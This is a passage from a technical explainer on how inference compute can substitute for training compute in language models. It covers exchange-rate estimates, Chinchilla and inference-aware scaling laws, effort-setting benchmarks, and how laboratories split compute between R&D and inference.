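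Several features of the test make the contrast larger than it would be in ordinary use. Du and colleagues selected the questions on which the models differed most in length. They also always took the most probable next token, which can make reasoning models repeat themselves endlessly. Such repetition may partly explain why the 9B model averaged 200,000 tokens on the mathematics problems, of which it solved only 9%. Output length was also left to each model, so the results describe the models' default behavior and don't show how the 9B model would have done with a good verifier and a fixed budget.

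The comparison also changes when measured in price instead of FLOPs. The 9B model's run cost less than a third as much as the largest model's, although Du and colleagues argue that long answers can make small models more expensive to use. Per correct answer, the two cost about the same, 8 and 9 cents. A token from the largest model costs almost 16 times as much as one from the 9B model but takes only 1.9 times the FLOPs, probably in part because a provider has to keep all 397 billion parameters in memory.

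Other comparisons support the pattern that larger models write less. *When to Think and When to Look* (2025) reports that in two families of models for images and text, answers got shorter at every level of difficulty as the models grew from 4 to 8 to 32 billion parameters. *Exstill* cites Anthropic's result that on a programming benchmark, Claude Opus 4.5 at medium effort matched the best score of Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model from a lower tier, with 76% fewer output tokens. Anthropic doesn't publish the models' sizes, but Opus would have used less compute unless it had more than about four times as many active parameters as Sonnet.

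*ThinkBrake* (2025) found the same tendency with one exception, Qwen3-Next-80B, which wrote much longer reasoning than Qwen3-32B. However, Qwen3-Next-80B has only about 3 billion active parameters, so it is the smaller model in terms of FLOPs per token.

A larger model that writes a shorter answer can also finish sooner, even when it doesn't save compute. *Rethinking Model Efficiency* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) timed vision-language models on one H100. An 8-billion-parameter model wrote 128 tokens in about 2.7 seconds, while a 2-billion-parameter model took about 4.1 seconds to write 256, although the larger model used twice the FLOPs. Sadhukhan and colleagues' *Kinetics* results, which count memory reads, also favour larger models with shorter answers.

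Boizard, Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues avoid many of OckBench's complications with a controlled experiment in *Scale or Reason*. They trained models of five sizes, from 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, either to answer directly or to reason first, kept everything else the same, and tested them on 18 benchmarks. At matched FLOPs, models that answered directly were usually at or near the best available combination of accuracy and compute. Reasoning models were too, but only on open-ended tasks and only from 7 billion parameters upward. A developer with enough compute for the extra reasoning tokens of one of the smallest models would usually have done better to use a larger model that answered directly.

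## How much inference compute replaces a tenfold cut in training compute

Most published estimates imply that a model trained with a tenth of the compute needs 10 to 30 times as much inference compute to reach the same accuracy. The lowest estimate is about 4 times and the highest about 100 times. The estimates differ partly because some methods of using extra inference compute replace more training compute than others, and partly because some researchers count FLOPs and others count tokens.

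The exchange rate is the number of orders of magnitude (OOMs) of inference compute that replace one OOM of training compute at equal accuracy. For two systems with the same score, it is

exchange rate = log₁₀(ratio of inference compute) / log₁₀(ratio of training compute)

At a rate of 1, making up for a tenfold cut in training compute takes ten times the inference compute. At a rate of 1.2 it takes about 16 times as much, and at 2 it takes 100 times as much.

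Amer and colleagues tested an early checkpoint and the final checkpoint of the 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model. The final one had 1.8 times as much training, and the early one needed about twice as many samples to match it. The base-10 logarithms of these ratios are 0.25 for training and 0.30 for samples, so the rate of exchange, the second divided by the first, is 1.2. Applying that rate to a tenfold cut would be a long extrapolation, and an iso-accuracy curve gets steeper as training compute falls. The scores were also pass@k, which assumes a perfect verifier.

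### Tree search in the game of Hex

In *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, Jones (2021) measured the rate at which test-time compute replaces training compute in the board game Hex. Two players take turns placing stones on a board of hexagonal cells, and each tries to connect two opposite sides. Jones used AlphaZero, which trains a neural network through games against itself. The network outputs promising moves and an estimate of who is winning. During a game, a tree search uses the network to look ahead. Each position the search examines is called a node, and each additional node takes more test-time compute. A program with a less-trained network can therefore compensate by searching more nodes.

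On a 9×9 board, ten times the training compute replaced about 15 times the test-time compute, or about 1.2 orders of magnitude of test-time compute for each order of magnitude of training compute. The trade ended when the search was down to a single node. The program then examines only the current position and plays the move its network ranks highest, so more training can't reduce the search further.

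Hex suits this measurement because small networks can play it, so researchers can train many of them by the same method and vary little except the compute. But search in Hex can use the rules to determine exactly which moves are legal and who has won, an advantage that language models usually lack.

### Five techniques and their rates

Villalobos and Atkinson (2023) collected evidence on several techniques for Epoch AI in *Trading Off Compute in Training and Inference*. For each, they estimated the span, meaning how far a developer can usefully trade one kind of compute for the other. They ended each span where the marginal exchange became worse than 6 to 1. The first two columns of numbers below are their estimates, which Epoch AI reproduces, and the last two come from dividing one span by the other.

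| Technique | Training span (OOMs) | Inference span (OOMs) | Average exchange rate | Inference compute for a tenfold cut in training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Less overtraining | 1.2 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 4 times |
| Monte Carlo tree search | 1.6 | 1.6 | 1.0 | 10 times |
| Less pruning | about 1 | about 1 | about 1.0 | 10 times |
| Repeated sampling, costly verification | 1 | 1.45 | 1.45 | 28 times |
| Repeated sampling, cheap verification | 3 | 6 | 2.0 | 100 times |

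**Overtraining** produces a small model that performs as well as a larger one trained on less data. It takes more training compute but fewer FLOPs per generated token. To save training compute, a developer has to train a larger model on fewer tokens instead. Of the exchanges in the table, this one adds the least inference compute, but a developer who already trains at about 20 tokens per parameter can't use it. In 2023, Villalobos and Atkinson placed the models of the time near that ratio. Developers have since moved away from it. Ruiloba Portilla estimates that new models shrink by about 42% a year relative to the best size for their training compute.

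The exchange rate also gets worse as models become more overtrained. Villalobos and Atkinson estimate that matching Hoffmann and colleagues' Chinchilla model with a tenth of its inference compute would take about 100 times its training compute.

**Tree search** has a rate of 1 in their estimate, slightly below Jones's 1.2. Its span suddenly shrinks towards zero as a program approaches perfect play, because the search has few mistakes left to correct.

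**Pruning** removes parameters that contribute little to a model's predictions. Training a large model and then pruning it takes more compute than training a small one, but the pruned model can perform better than a small model of the same size. Like overtraining, pruning uses extra training compute to reduce FLOPs per token, so a developer can save training compute with it only by pruning less.

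**Repeated sampling** has two rows because the rate depends on how easily the system can recognise a right answer. Villalobos and Atkinson use AlphaCode, a DeepMind system that generated many programs for each contest problem, as their example of when answers are hard to verify. They estimate that a version with a tenth of the training compute could match it with about 1.5 orders of magnitude more inference compute.

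When answers are easy to check, as with a proof checker or a complete set of tests, inference can replace much more of the training compute. A developer can cut training a thousandfold and generate a million times as much. This exchange also requires more extra inference for each tenfold cut than any other in the table, so it makes sense only for small numbers of questions. Suppose a model takes 10²⁴ FLOPs to train and 10¹⁴ FLOPs per answer. With a thousandth of the training and a million times the inference, each answer would take 10²⁰ FLOPs, and the system would use up the saved training compute after about 10,000 answers. When answers are hard to check, the compute saved by a tenfold cut would last for about 330 million answers.

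Villalobos and Atkinson expected few economically important tasks to have answers that are so easy to check, though they named hacking and chip design as possible exceptions. For the other techniques, their rule of thumb is that cutting either training or inference compute by about 1 OOM requires increasing the other by "somewhat more than 1 OOM". Epoch AI rounds this to a one-for-one trade when it derives how a developer should divide compute between training and inference.

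In Forethought's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, Toby Ord states the rate in the opposite direction. He cites both Jones, and Villalobos and Atkinson, for the estimate that ten times the inference compute often improves performance as much as 0.5 to 1 orders of magnitude of extra pretraining compute. Inverted, that is 1 to 2 orders of magnitude of inference compute for each order of magnitude of training compute, so a tenfold cut in training would take 10 to 100 times the inference compute.

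### Why combined techniques save less than their sum

If two techniques each saved 1 OOM of training compute and worked independently, together they would save 2. Villalobos and Atkinson found at least one case where the savings added up fully, but they consider it unusual. They expect combinations to save at most about 2 to 3 OOMs, unless solutions are easy to verify, and they expect little from adding a third technique.

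Techniques interfere with each other when they work in the same way. Overtraining and pruning both produce a model with fewer parameters, and a small model trained on a lot of data has fewer parameters that pruning can remove without hurting performance. Overtraining combines better with tree search, because overtraining changes the size of the network and tree search changes how often the program runs it.

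Two ways of generating more tokens can also recover many of the same questions, so their gains don't fully add. Suppose a less-trained model fails 40 questions that a better-trained one answers correctly, and that longer reasoning and majority voting would each recover 20 of them on their own. If 15 of those questions are the same, combining the methods recovers 25 questions instead of 40. The system still needs the compute for both, since each answer in the vote now contains a longer chain of reasoning.

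### Reasoning models on GPQA Diamond

Villalobos and Atkinson gave no rate for chain of thought. In 2023 a model usually either reasoned step by step or didn't, so there was no range of lengths to measure. Today's reasoning models generate from a few hundred to many thousands of tokens. In August 2026, Ruiloba Portilla estimated a rate from published results for models with and without reasoning training.

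His main figure comes from GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. According to Artificial Analysis' *GPQA Diamond Benchmark*, PhD-level experts answer 65% of them correctly, and skilled people from other fields answer 34% even with web access. Ruiloba Portilla grouped the results by training compute and number of tokens, as he did for his iso-accuracy curves, but this time with training bands half an order of magnitude wide. He averaged the ten highest scores in each group, joined the averages within each training band with a line, and read off where the line crossed 70%.

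The line for models trained with about 10²⁵ FLOPs crossed at 111,300 tokens, and the line for 10²⁴ FLOPs crossed at 1.6 million. He describes the difference as 1.4 OOMs, but 1.6 million is 14.4 times 111,300, which is about 1.2 OOMs. That matches Jones's rate for Hex, though partly by coincidence, because the figure here is for tokens and Jones's is for compute.

Ruiloba Portilla took the token counts from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models independently and defines token usage as the total for running an evaluation. He counted only output tokens, not prompts. Dividing the totals by the benchmark's 198 questions gives about 8,100 tokens per question for the less-trained models and 560 for the better-trained ones. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* lists ten attempts per question for AIME 2025 but gives no number for GPQA Diamond. If the company ran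 the questions several times, each answer was shorter than these figures, but the ratio of 14.4 stays the same as long as all models had the same number of attempts.

### From tokens to FLOPs

A model with a tenth of the training compute is often smaller, so it uses fewer FLOPs per token. The table applies 2nw to the GPQA result for three ways of cutting training compute tenfold.

| How the developer cuts training tenfold | Tokens | FLOPs per token | Inference FLOPs | Exchange rate |
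|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same size, a tenth of the training tokens | 14.4 times | the same | 14.4 times | 1.2 |
| About a third of both | 14.4 times | about a third | 4.6 times | 0.7 |
| A tenth of the size, same training tokens | 14.4 times | a tenth | 1.4 times | 0.2 |

If a developer keeps the number of training tokens per parameter constant, as in the middle row, generating 14 times as many tokens takes less than five times the inference compute. Most leading developers don't publish model sizes, so we can't tell which row fits the models in the comparison.

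Counting memory reads would raise the figures again. Sadhukhan and colleagues' formula implies that a model with OLMo-2-32B's design uses about 4.5 times as many resources per token for an 8,100-token answer as for a 560-token one. That would roughly cancel the saving in the middle row if the smaller model's cache were as large relative to its size.

The rate is also uncertain because of the widths of the bands, since two models in bands a full OOM apart can differ in training compute by 0.5 to 1.5 OOMs. If the models near the crossing points lay at the extremes, the rate in tokens would be 2.3 or 0.8. The training compute of most closed models is itself an estimate. Averaging the ten best scores favours groups with many models, since the ten best of fifty are usually better than the ten best of twelve.

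The answer lengths suggest that the models also differ in post-training. An answer of 560 tokens usually comes from a model that works through a question briefly, while 8,100 tokens is typical of a reasoning model. The comparison is therefore probably between less-trained models that developers taught to reason and more heavily trained models that they didn't. If so, better post-training made up for part of the tenfold cut in training compute.

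In Ruiloba Portilla's second example, a test of reasoning over long documents, models trained with 10²³ to 10²⁴ FLOPs needed about ten times as many output tokens as those trained with 10²⁴ to 10²⁵. But each question in this test comes with about 100,000 tokens of input, according to Artificial Analysis. If the output grew from 1,000 tokens to 10,000, the total processed would rise by only 9%, from 101,000 to 110,000. A less-trained model with a third of the parameters would then use less inference compute than the better-trained one, even though it generated ten times as many output tokens.

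### Plateaus across models and over time

An exchange rate is useful only where extra tokens still raise the score. Ruiloba Portilla found plateaus in every release period, and on most of the benchmarks he analysed, they came at higher token counts in later periods. Newer models also scored higher with the same number of tokens. The gain from each tenfold increase in tokens showed no consistent trend, although on AIME it declined steadily.

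These plateaus come from comparing different models, so they don't prove that any single model stopped improving. The runs with the most tokens may come from models that generate more text than they need, and a better model might still have improved at the same length. On GPQA Diamond, the best models also have few questions left to get right. Artificial Analysis lists GPT-6 Astra at 96.3% with its second-highest effort setting and 96.1% with the highest, a difference of less than one of the benchmark's 198 questions.

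### gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b

Two open models that OpenAI released on the same day allow a closer comparison. Both are mixture-of-experts models. The smaller, gpt-oss-20b, has 21 billion parameters and uses 3.6 billion for each token. The larger, gpt-oss-120b, has 117 billion and uses 5.1 billion. Epoch AI estimates that the larger model took 9 times as much compute to train.

Ruiloba Portilla compared a larger and a smaller model on several benchmarks at low and high effort, a setting that controls how long a model reasons before it answers. The larger model scored higher at every token budget, but how much each model gained from extra tokens varied a great deal. On SciCode, a set of scientific programming problems, the larger model's gain was 5.15 times the smaller one's. On τ²-bench, which simulates customer service, the smaller model gained more. The larger model tended to gain more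 than the smaller one on harder benchmarks.

He describes these as gains per additional token, but his calculation divides the change in score by the change in the logarithm of the token count, so the ratio of 5.15 compares gains per tenfold increase in tokens. Each gain is also calculated from only two test results. If the smaller model barely improved on SciCode, a change of a point or two in its score could greatly alter the ratio.

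Token counts track inference compute more closely for this pair than for the GPQA groups, because the larger model uses only 1.4 times as many FLOPs per token. The smaller model therefore uses more inference compute once it needs more than 1.4 times as many tokens. If both models had the same number of training tokens per parameter, a ninefold difference in training compute would mean a threefold difference in size. Assuming that here would overstate the smaller model's per-token advantage by a factor of two.

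The ninefold figure is uncertain. The larger model's estimated training compute is 4.94 × 10²⁴ FLOPs. Dividing that by six times its active parameters gives 161 trillion training tokens, while the same calculation for the smaller model gives 25 trillion. Epoch AI puts the usual amount for modern language models at around 10 trillion, so the larger model's estimate must either include a great deal of compute besides pretraining or be too high.

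### The value of reasoning training

Researchers can also express an improvement in post-training as an amount of training compute. Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* (August 2025) uses the relationship between pretraining compute and benchmark scores to estimate how much pretraining compute GPT-4o, an OpenAI model without reasoning training, would have needed to match o1, the company's first reasoning model. The compute-equivalent gain is this estimate divided by the pretraining compute the ordinary model actually used. For early reasoning models, the gain was around 10 on GPQA, MATH and a set of practice problems for AIME.

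Epoch AI found that, among models trained with more than 10²⁴ FLOPs, GPQA Diamond scores rise by roughly 12 percentage points for every tenfold increase in training compute. Below that level, most models hardly beat random guessing.

The tenfold figure leaves out how much inference compute the reasoning model used, so it isn't an exchange rate between training and inference compute. It also combines the effect of reinforcement learning, which the developer does once, with the effect of longer answers, which take extra compute every time the model answers.

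This gain probably overlaps with Ruiloba Portilla's GPQA result. If reasoning training is worth ten times the pretraining compute, that alone could explain how reasoning models trained with 10²⁴ FLOPs match non-reasoning models trained with 10²⁵. The 14-fold difference in tokens would then reflect the extra inference compute needed to get the gain. A forecaster who multiplied a model's training compute by ten for reasoning training and then added a bonus for its longer answers would count the same improvement twice.

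### One model at several effort settings

Comparing the effort settings of one model avoids differences in size, data and post-training. It gives half of what an exchange rate requires, namely the gain in accuracy from extra tokens. The other half is the loss in accuracy from less training. When both are known for the same test,

exchange rate ≈ points lost per tenfold cut in training / points gained per tenfold increase in tokens

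*CaveBench* (2026) reports token counts and accuracy for two models. On each of its 200 questions, a model must work out a sequence of six physical events, and the answer is correct only if the whole sequence is correct. The last column is the change in accuracy from the previous setting divided by the change in the logarithm of the token count.

| Model | Effort | Output tokens per answer | Right sequences (%) | Points gained per tenfold increase in tokens |
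|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | Low | 520 | 59.5 | – |
| | Medium | 1,266 | 67.0 | 19 |
| | High | 3,330 | 73.0 | 14 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Low | 1,841 | 14.0 | – |
| | Medium | 5,345 | 20.5 | 14 |
| | High | 5,870 | 6.0 | falls |

GPT-6.1 Sol's accuracy rose at both steps, but the second step added fewer points per tenfold increase in tokens. Nobody has measured how much accuracy the model would lose on this test with a tenth of its training. If it lost 12 points, as on GPQA Diamond, and the less-trained model gained as much from extra tokens, it would need about 4 times as many tokens at the first step's rate of gain and 7 times as many at the second's. So even for one model, the number of extra tokens needed to replace a tenfold cut in training can depend on how long it already reasons.

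Gemini 3.8 Flash gained accuracy at medium effort, then lost most of it at high effort, although its answers grew by only 10%. That increase is unlikely to explain the fall by itself, so the effort setting may change more than the number of tokens. At its best setting, Gemini used ten times as many tokens as GPT-6.1 Sol did at low effort and answered about a third as many questions correctly. We can't calculate an exchange rate between training and inference compute for this pair because Gemini never reached the same accuracy.

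Results on longer tasks vary as much. *Argo-Bench* (2026) tests agents on data work typical of large companies. Kimi K3 gained 10.1 points from low to high effort and another 5.8 at maximum effort. Gemini 3.8 Flash rose from 18.3 at low effort to 26.9 at medium, then slipped to 26.2. Qwen 3.8 Max rose from 21.1 to 26.3, then fell to 24.4. Both drops are within the margin of error. Qwen was the only model to run out of context, which happened in 65 runs, because longer reasoning fills its shorter context window sooner. The shorter window may therefore explain part of its plateau.

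The same change in effort can have opposite effects on two tests. In *The Reasoning Tax* (2026), raising DeepSeek V4 Pro from high to maximum effort lowered its score by 1.7 points on GPQA Diamond and raised it by 2.4 on Humanity's Last Exam, a harder collection of expert questions. The drop amounts to about three of GPQA Diamond's 198 questions and could easily be chance.

Differences between neighbouring settings are often this small, and each setting's margin of error can hide them. *What Effort Level Should I Choose?* (2026) suggests comparing a model's settings question by question, since they all answer the same questions. This is a better test than checking whether two margins of error overlap. Repeated attempts also help, and the study uses ten for each of the 30 problems in AIME 2026. Agentic runs can be expensive, so the study had to limit one agentic benchmark to 44 tasks, where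 a single task changes the score by 2.3 points.

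## Choosing model size and training length when the inference load is known

A developer who hasn't trained a model yet can choose its size and training length to suit its expected use. If only training compute matters, the best choice is about 20 training tokens per parameter. If inference compute matters too, a smaller model trained for longer is better, because it uses fewer FLOPs for each token it processes after training. Repeated sampling favours an even smaller model, at least when the system can recognise a right answer.

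### The Chinchilla formula

Hoffmann and colleagues trained more than 400 models and fitted one formula to their losses. The loss is a model's average error in predicting the next token, so lower is better:

loss = E + A/nᵅ + B/tᵝ

E is the error that even a perfect model would make, because text is partly unpredictable. The second term is the extra error from having only n parameters, and the third is the extra error from training on only t tokens. The fitted values are E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28.

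Under a fixed training budget of 6nt FLOPs, a developer who makes the model 1% larger has to train it on 1% fewer tokens. The size term then falls by about α percent and the data term rises by about β percent. The loss is lowest where these two changes cancel out:

αA/nᵅ = βB/tᵝ

Because α and β are close to each other, n and t should grow at similar rates. With ten times the compute, the formula gives about 2.9 times the parameters and 3.5 times the tokens.

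The ratio of 20 tokens per parameter depends on the equation's fitted constants, and Hoffmann and colleagues' own constants give a different number. For the compute used to train Gopher, their formula gives 40 billion parameters, or about 60 tokens per parameter. They also estimated the best size more directly, by finding the model with the lowest loss at each level of compute. That method gave 67 billion parameters and 1.5 trillion tokens, or 22 tokens per parameter. The model they then trained, Chinchilla, had 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens, which is exactly 20 tokens per parameter.

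Later work supports the lower number. *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024) refitted the formula to the data and found a range of optimal ratios consistent with 20. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) tried three ways of counting the models' parameters, and the best ratio stayed near 20 with all three.

### Adding the model's lifetime use

Sardana, Portes and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Chinchilla-Optimal*, added inference to the problem. They fix the loss and look for the size and training length that minimise

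6nt + 2nW

where W is the number of tokens, in prompts and answers, that the model will process over its lifetime. They prove that this problem has no general closed-form solution, so they solve it numerically. The condition for the minimum is still simple:

αA/nᵅ = βB/tᵝ × (1 + W/3t)

With no inference, this is the Chinchilla condition. As W grows, the developer should accept a larger error from the model's size and compensate by training on more data. The change is small until W is comparable to 3t, where generating tokens takes as much compute as training.

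Their main example is a developer who plans a 13-billion-parameter model and expects it to process 2 trillion tokens. Training a 7-billion-parameter model to the same loss instead would save 1.7 × 10²² FLOPs, or 17% of the total. The table shows where the saving comes from and extends the example to smaller models and a heavier load. The training token counts in the last three rows come from solving the loss formula with Sardana and colleagues' constants, including the less rounded exponents 0.336 and 0.283.

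| Parameters | Training tokens | Tokens per parameter | Training FLOPs | Total FLOPs, W = 2 trillion | Total FLOPs, W = 20 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13 billion | 0.58 trillion | 44 | 4.5 × 10²² | 9.7 × 10²² | 5.7 × 10²³ |
| 7 billion | 1.2 trillion | 177 | 5.2 × 10²² | 8.0 × 10²² | 3.3 × 10²³ |
| 4 billion | 3.7 trillion | 930 | 8.9 × 10²² | 1.05 × 10²³ | 2.5 × 10²³ |
| 3 billion | 8.7 trillion | 2,900 | 1.6 × 10²³ | 1.7 × 10²³ | 2.8 × 10²³ |

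The 13-billion-parameter model has 44 training tokens per parameter because Sardana and colleagues apply Hoffmann and colleagues' formula directly instead of using the rule of 20 tokens per parameter.

Going from 13 to 7 billion parameters increases training compute by only 16%, because near the training optimum a change in size hardly affects the compute needed to reach a given loss. After about 600 billion tokens of use, the smaller model has saved as much inference compute as the extra training required. Reducing the size further takes much more training. A 3-billion-parameter model needs more than three times the training compute of the 13-billion one, and according to the formula, a model with fewer than about 1.3 billion parameters could not reach the same loss with any amount of data.

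The saving is smaller when the inference load is light compared with the training data. If a model must match the quality of a 7-billion-parameter Chinchilla-style model and will process 200 billion tokens at inference, the best size is 5.4 billion parameters, which saves only 2.6%.

### Whether very long training keeps working

Most of Hoffmann and colleagues' training runs used fewer than 100 tokens per parameter, so the lower rows of the table rely on extrapolation. To test this extrapolation, Sardana and colleagues trained 47 models with 150 million to 6 billion parameters. The smallest got up to 10,000 tokens per parameter and the others at most 1,000. The loss kept falling in every case and average scores on a large set of benchmarks kept rising, with no sign of a point beyond which more data stops helping.

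But when Sardana and colleagues fitted the formula only to their runs with up to 100 tokens per parameter, it overestimated how far the loss would fall with much longer training. A real 4-billion-parameter model would therefore probably need more than 3.7 trillion tokens to match the 13-billion-parameter one, and the best size for a heavy inference load is somewhat larger than the formula suggests.

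Minimising dollar cost favours small models more strongly than minimising FLOPs does. Sardana and colleagues calculated costs for a service whose chips run at 50% of peak speed in training and 1% when generating text, assuming cheaper chips and lower-precision arithmetic for inference. For a model that matches the quality of a 30-billion-parameter one and will process 5 trillion tokens during inference, training a 16.4-billion-parameter model on 3.3 trillion tokens minimises FLOPs and saves 16% of the compute, while training an 8.6-billion-parameter model on 12.1 trillion tokens minimises cost and saves 58% of the money. A service that answers many users at once should run its chips at far more than 1% of peak speed, so its best choice probably lies between these two models.

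The analysis assumes that the developer can predict W before training, and that models with the same loss will process the same number of tokens. It also assumes that a larger W only adds compute, and that generating more text never makes an answer better.

### Choosing size, data and samples together

Roberts and colleagues removed that last restriction by letting the developer choose the number of samples, k, as well as n and t. They set two separate budgets:

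6nt ≤ training budget

2nk ≤ inference budget

A model half the size can therefore draw twice as many samples. The goal is to maximise pass@k, which Roberts and colleagues modelled in two ways.

**Modelling the loss.** The first model adds a term for samples to the Chinchilla formula and predicts the average of −log(pass@k) over the questions:

loss = E + A/nᵅ + B/tᵝ + G/kᵞ

The constants are new ones, fitted to the test questions. Since k equals the inference budget divided by 2n, a larger model gets fewer samples, and the last term grows with n. The condition for the best model becomes

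αA/nᵅ = βB/tᵝ + γG/kᵞ

Like W in Sardana and colleagues' condition, the extra term on the right makes a smaller model with more training the best choice. One simplifying assumption is that k samples lower the loss by the same amount for every model. Schaeffer and colleagues found that the relationship between pass@k and training compute changes with k, which suggests that the reduction varies between models.

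**Modelling the accuracy.** The second model predicts pass@k itself. It uses an S-shaped curve to convert the Chinchilla loss into an average success rate per sample. It then uses a Beta distribution, a flexible distribution over values between 0 and 1, to describe how success rates vary between questions, and calculates pass@k from it. Applying the average success rate to every question would overestimate pass@k, as with Chen and colleagues' three programming problems.

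Roberts and colleagues fitted both models to 106 checkpoints with 5 to 901 million parameters, trained on about 50 million to 120 billion tokens. They took 85 from an earlier scaling study and trained the other 21 themselves, for much longer relative to their size. The test had eight sets of short questions, four from existing benchmarks and four written by other language models.

Under both fitted models, the optimal language model is far smaller and trained on far more tokens per parameter than under Chinchilla scaling. The second fitted model gives the more extreme overtraining. Roberts and colleagues extrapolate these results to training runs of 10²⁵ FLOPs, about 400,000 times their largest run, so the exact sizes at that scale are guesses. They also fitted both models to only the 85 earlier checkpoints and predicted the 21 overtrained ones, which is a better test. The average error was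 2.8% for the loss model and 8.4% for the accuracy model, and both were somewhat too optimistic.

### A 37-million-parameter model against one with 455 million

Roberts and colleagues also compared real checkpoints at equal budgets of 2.56 × 10¹⁹ FLOPs for training and 2 × 10⁹ for inference. On LAMBADA, a test in which the model has to predict the last word of a passage, the best overtrained model had 37 million parameters and the best Chinchilla-style model had 455 million. Dividing the two budgets by 6n and 2n shows what each model got for the same compute:

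| | 37 million parameters | 455 million parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Training tokens | 115 billion | 9.4 billion |
| Training tokens per parameter | 3,100 | 21 |
| Samples per question | 27 | 2 |
| Pass@k | 49.9% | 27.3% |

The small model solved almost twice as many questions. The overtrained model also won on the other seven tests, but LAMBADA is the fairest comparison. On the other tests, the Chinchilla-style models had much less training than the 20-token rule recommends. On five of them, the model had 901 million parameters, which left it about 5 training tokens per parameter and a single sample. On the remaining two, it had 611 million parameters and about 11 tokens per parameter. Several of the scores are also very low. On ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, the overtrained model scored 0.14% and the Chinchilla-style model scored 0.07%.

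Overtrained models kept their advantage when Roberts and colleagues fine-tuned the checkpoints on three of the benchmarks, though the advantage shrank in some cases. On SciQ, a set of science exam questions, the best overtrained model scored 56.1% and the best Chinchilla-style model 29.0% after ordinary fine-tuning. When the fine-tuning used only the answers as training targets, the scores were 66.8% and 57.6%. Overtraining was still optimal under both fitted models, but to a lesser degree than before fine-tuning, which fits earlier evidence that overtrained models are harder to fine-tune.

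The scoring favours the small model. Roberts and colleagues calculated pass@k from the probability that each model assigns to the right answer, so the 37-million-parameter model succeeds if any of 27 guesses is right. A majority vote would usually return a model's most likely word, and the larger model's most likely word is probably right more often. The result applies best to tasks with a reliable way to check answers, such as programming problems with complete tests.

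The inference budget covers one forward pass per sample, as if each answer were one token long and the prompt took no compute. For LAMBADA, this understates the small model's advantage. If a passage is 80 tokens long, reading it with the 455-million-parameter model and drawing two samples takes as much compute as reading it with the small model and drawing about 930 samples. For long answers, the budget can overstate the small model's advantage, because small models often generate more tokens per answer and, as Sadhukhan and colleagues found, have large caches for their size.

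It's also unclear how well results from a model with 37 million parameters apply to models a thousand times larger. None of the checkpoints could write a long chain of reasoning, and the questions had to be simple enough for them to answer. The direction of the result is more reliable than its magnitude. If a developer knows a system will draw many samples and can check them, a smaller model trained for longer is a better choice than the 20-token rule suggests.

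### How to divide compute between training and inference

Roberts and colleagues take the training and inference budgets as given, so their method can't show whether a developer should move compute from one to the other. Ege Erdil of Epoch AI derived a rule for that decision using only the exchange rate between training and inference compute, in the article that introduced the one-for-one trade between them.

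Suppose a plan uses T FLOPs for training and I for lifetime inference, and that x orders of magnitude of inference compute replace one of training. Changing training by a factor of 10⁻ˢ and inference by 10ˣˢ leaves performance the same, and the total becomes

T × 10⁻ˢ + I × 10ˣˢ

If the original plan already used the least compute, a tiny change in s can't reduce this total, so its derivative at s = 0 must be zero, which gives T = xI. Cutting training compute by 1% saves 0.01T and requires x% more inference compute, or 0.01xI, and total compute is lowest when these amounts are equal. The share of compute that should go to training is therefore x/(1 + x). Erdil writes this as α/(α + β), where β orders of magnitude of training compute replace α orders of magnitude of inference compute. His α and β are unrelated to the exponents in the Chinchilla formula.

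Erdil's example has a total budget of 300 zettaFLOP and an exchange rate of 2. Under the rule, 200 goes to training and 100 to inference. A laboratory that instead spent 150 on each could get the same performance by raising training to 189 and cutting inference to 95, which would reduce the total to about 283. An equal split therefore wastes less than 6% of the budget even when the exchange rate is 2, so a laboratory doesn't need to know the rate precisely to get close to the best plan.

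Villalobos and Atkinson estimated average rates from 0.6 to 2, which correspond to training shares of 38% to 67%. The optimal split would give one side ten times as much compute as the other only if x were 10 or 0.1. This is why Erdil expects laboratories to use roughly equal amounts of compute for training and inference.

The rule needs only the exchange rate near the chosen plan, but that rate changes with the amount of overtraining. In Sardana and colleagues' example, the 7-billion-parameter plan uses 5.2 × 10²² FLOPs for training and 2.8 × 10²² for inference, so by Erdil's rule the rate there should be about 1.9. The rate is much higher at the training optimum, where a slightly smaller model saves inference compute for almost no extra training compute, and it falls as overtraining increases. A developer should keep extending the training until the rate has fallen to the ratio of training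 compute to inference compute.

Erdil thinks the rule is most likely to fail if laboratories run out of ways to reduce inference compute by using more training compute. If a developer has already overtrained and pruned a model as far as is useful and inference still uses most of the compute, there may be no way to move closer to an equal split. The rule also assumes that the developer knows future demand.

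### How laboratories divide their compute

Erdil started from a rough check of this kind in 2024. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had said the company generated about 100 billion tokens a day, or 36 trillion a year. Training a model on 10 trillion tokens takes as much compute as generating 30 trillion with it, so a year of generation took close to the same compute as a training run of that length. This assumes that the model being trained and the models answering users are the same size.

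Newer estimates cover research and development (R&D) as a whole. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), OpenAI split its compute about evenly between R&D and inference in 2025. R&D had taken the larger share the year before. Epoch AI also collected spending figures for three other companies. The shares in the last column exclude staff and other costs.

| Company and period | R&D compute | Inference compute | R&D share of the two |
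|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2025 | not given | not given | about 50% |
| Anthropic, 2025 | $4.1 billion | $2.7 billion | 60% |
| MiniMax, January to September 2025 | $142 million | $38 million | 79% |
| Z.ai, January to June 2025 | $183 million | $9 million | 95% |

The figures for MiniMax and Z.ai, two Chinese developers, come from their stock market listing documents. The Anthropic figures come from press reports, and Epoch AI estimated Anthropic's inference spending from a reported gross margin of 40%. Erdil's argument works in dollars as well as in FLOPs, so using spending figures isn't a problem in itself.

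Counting all R&D compute as training puts OpenAI and Anthropic, but not the two smaller companies, close to the predicted parity. This overstates T in Erdil's formula, because companies also use R&D compute for experiments, synthetic data and models that they never release (Denain and Wu, 2026, *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*). If final runs took less than half of OpenAI's R&D compute in 2025, they took less than a third of its compute for final runs and inference combined. For Anthropic the limit would be 43%. By Erdil's rule, such shares would be optimal only at exchange rates below 0.5 for OpenAI and 0.76 for Anthropic, which are at or below the low end of the published estimates.

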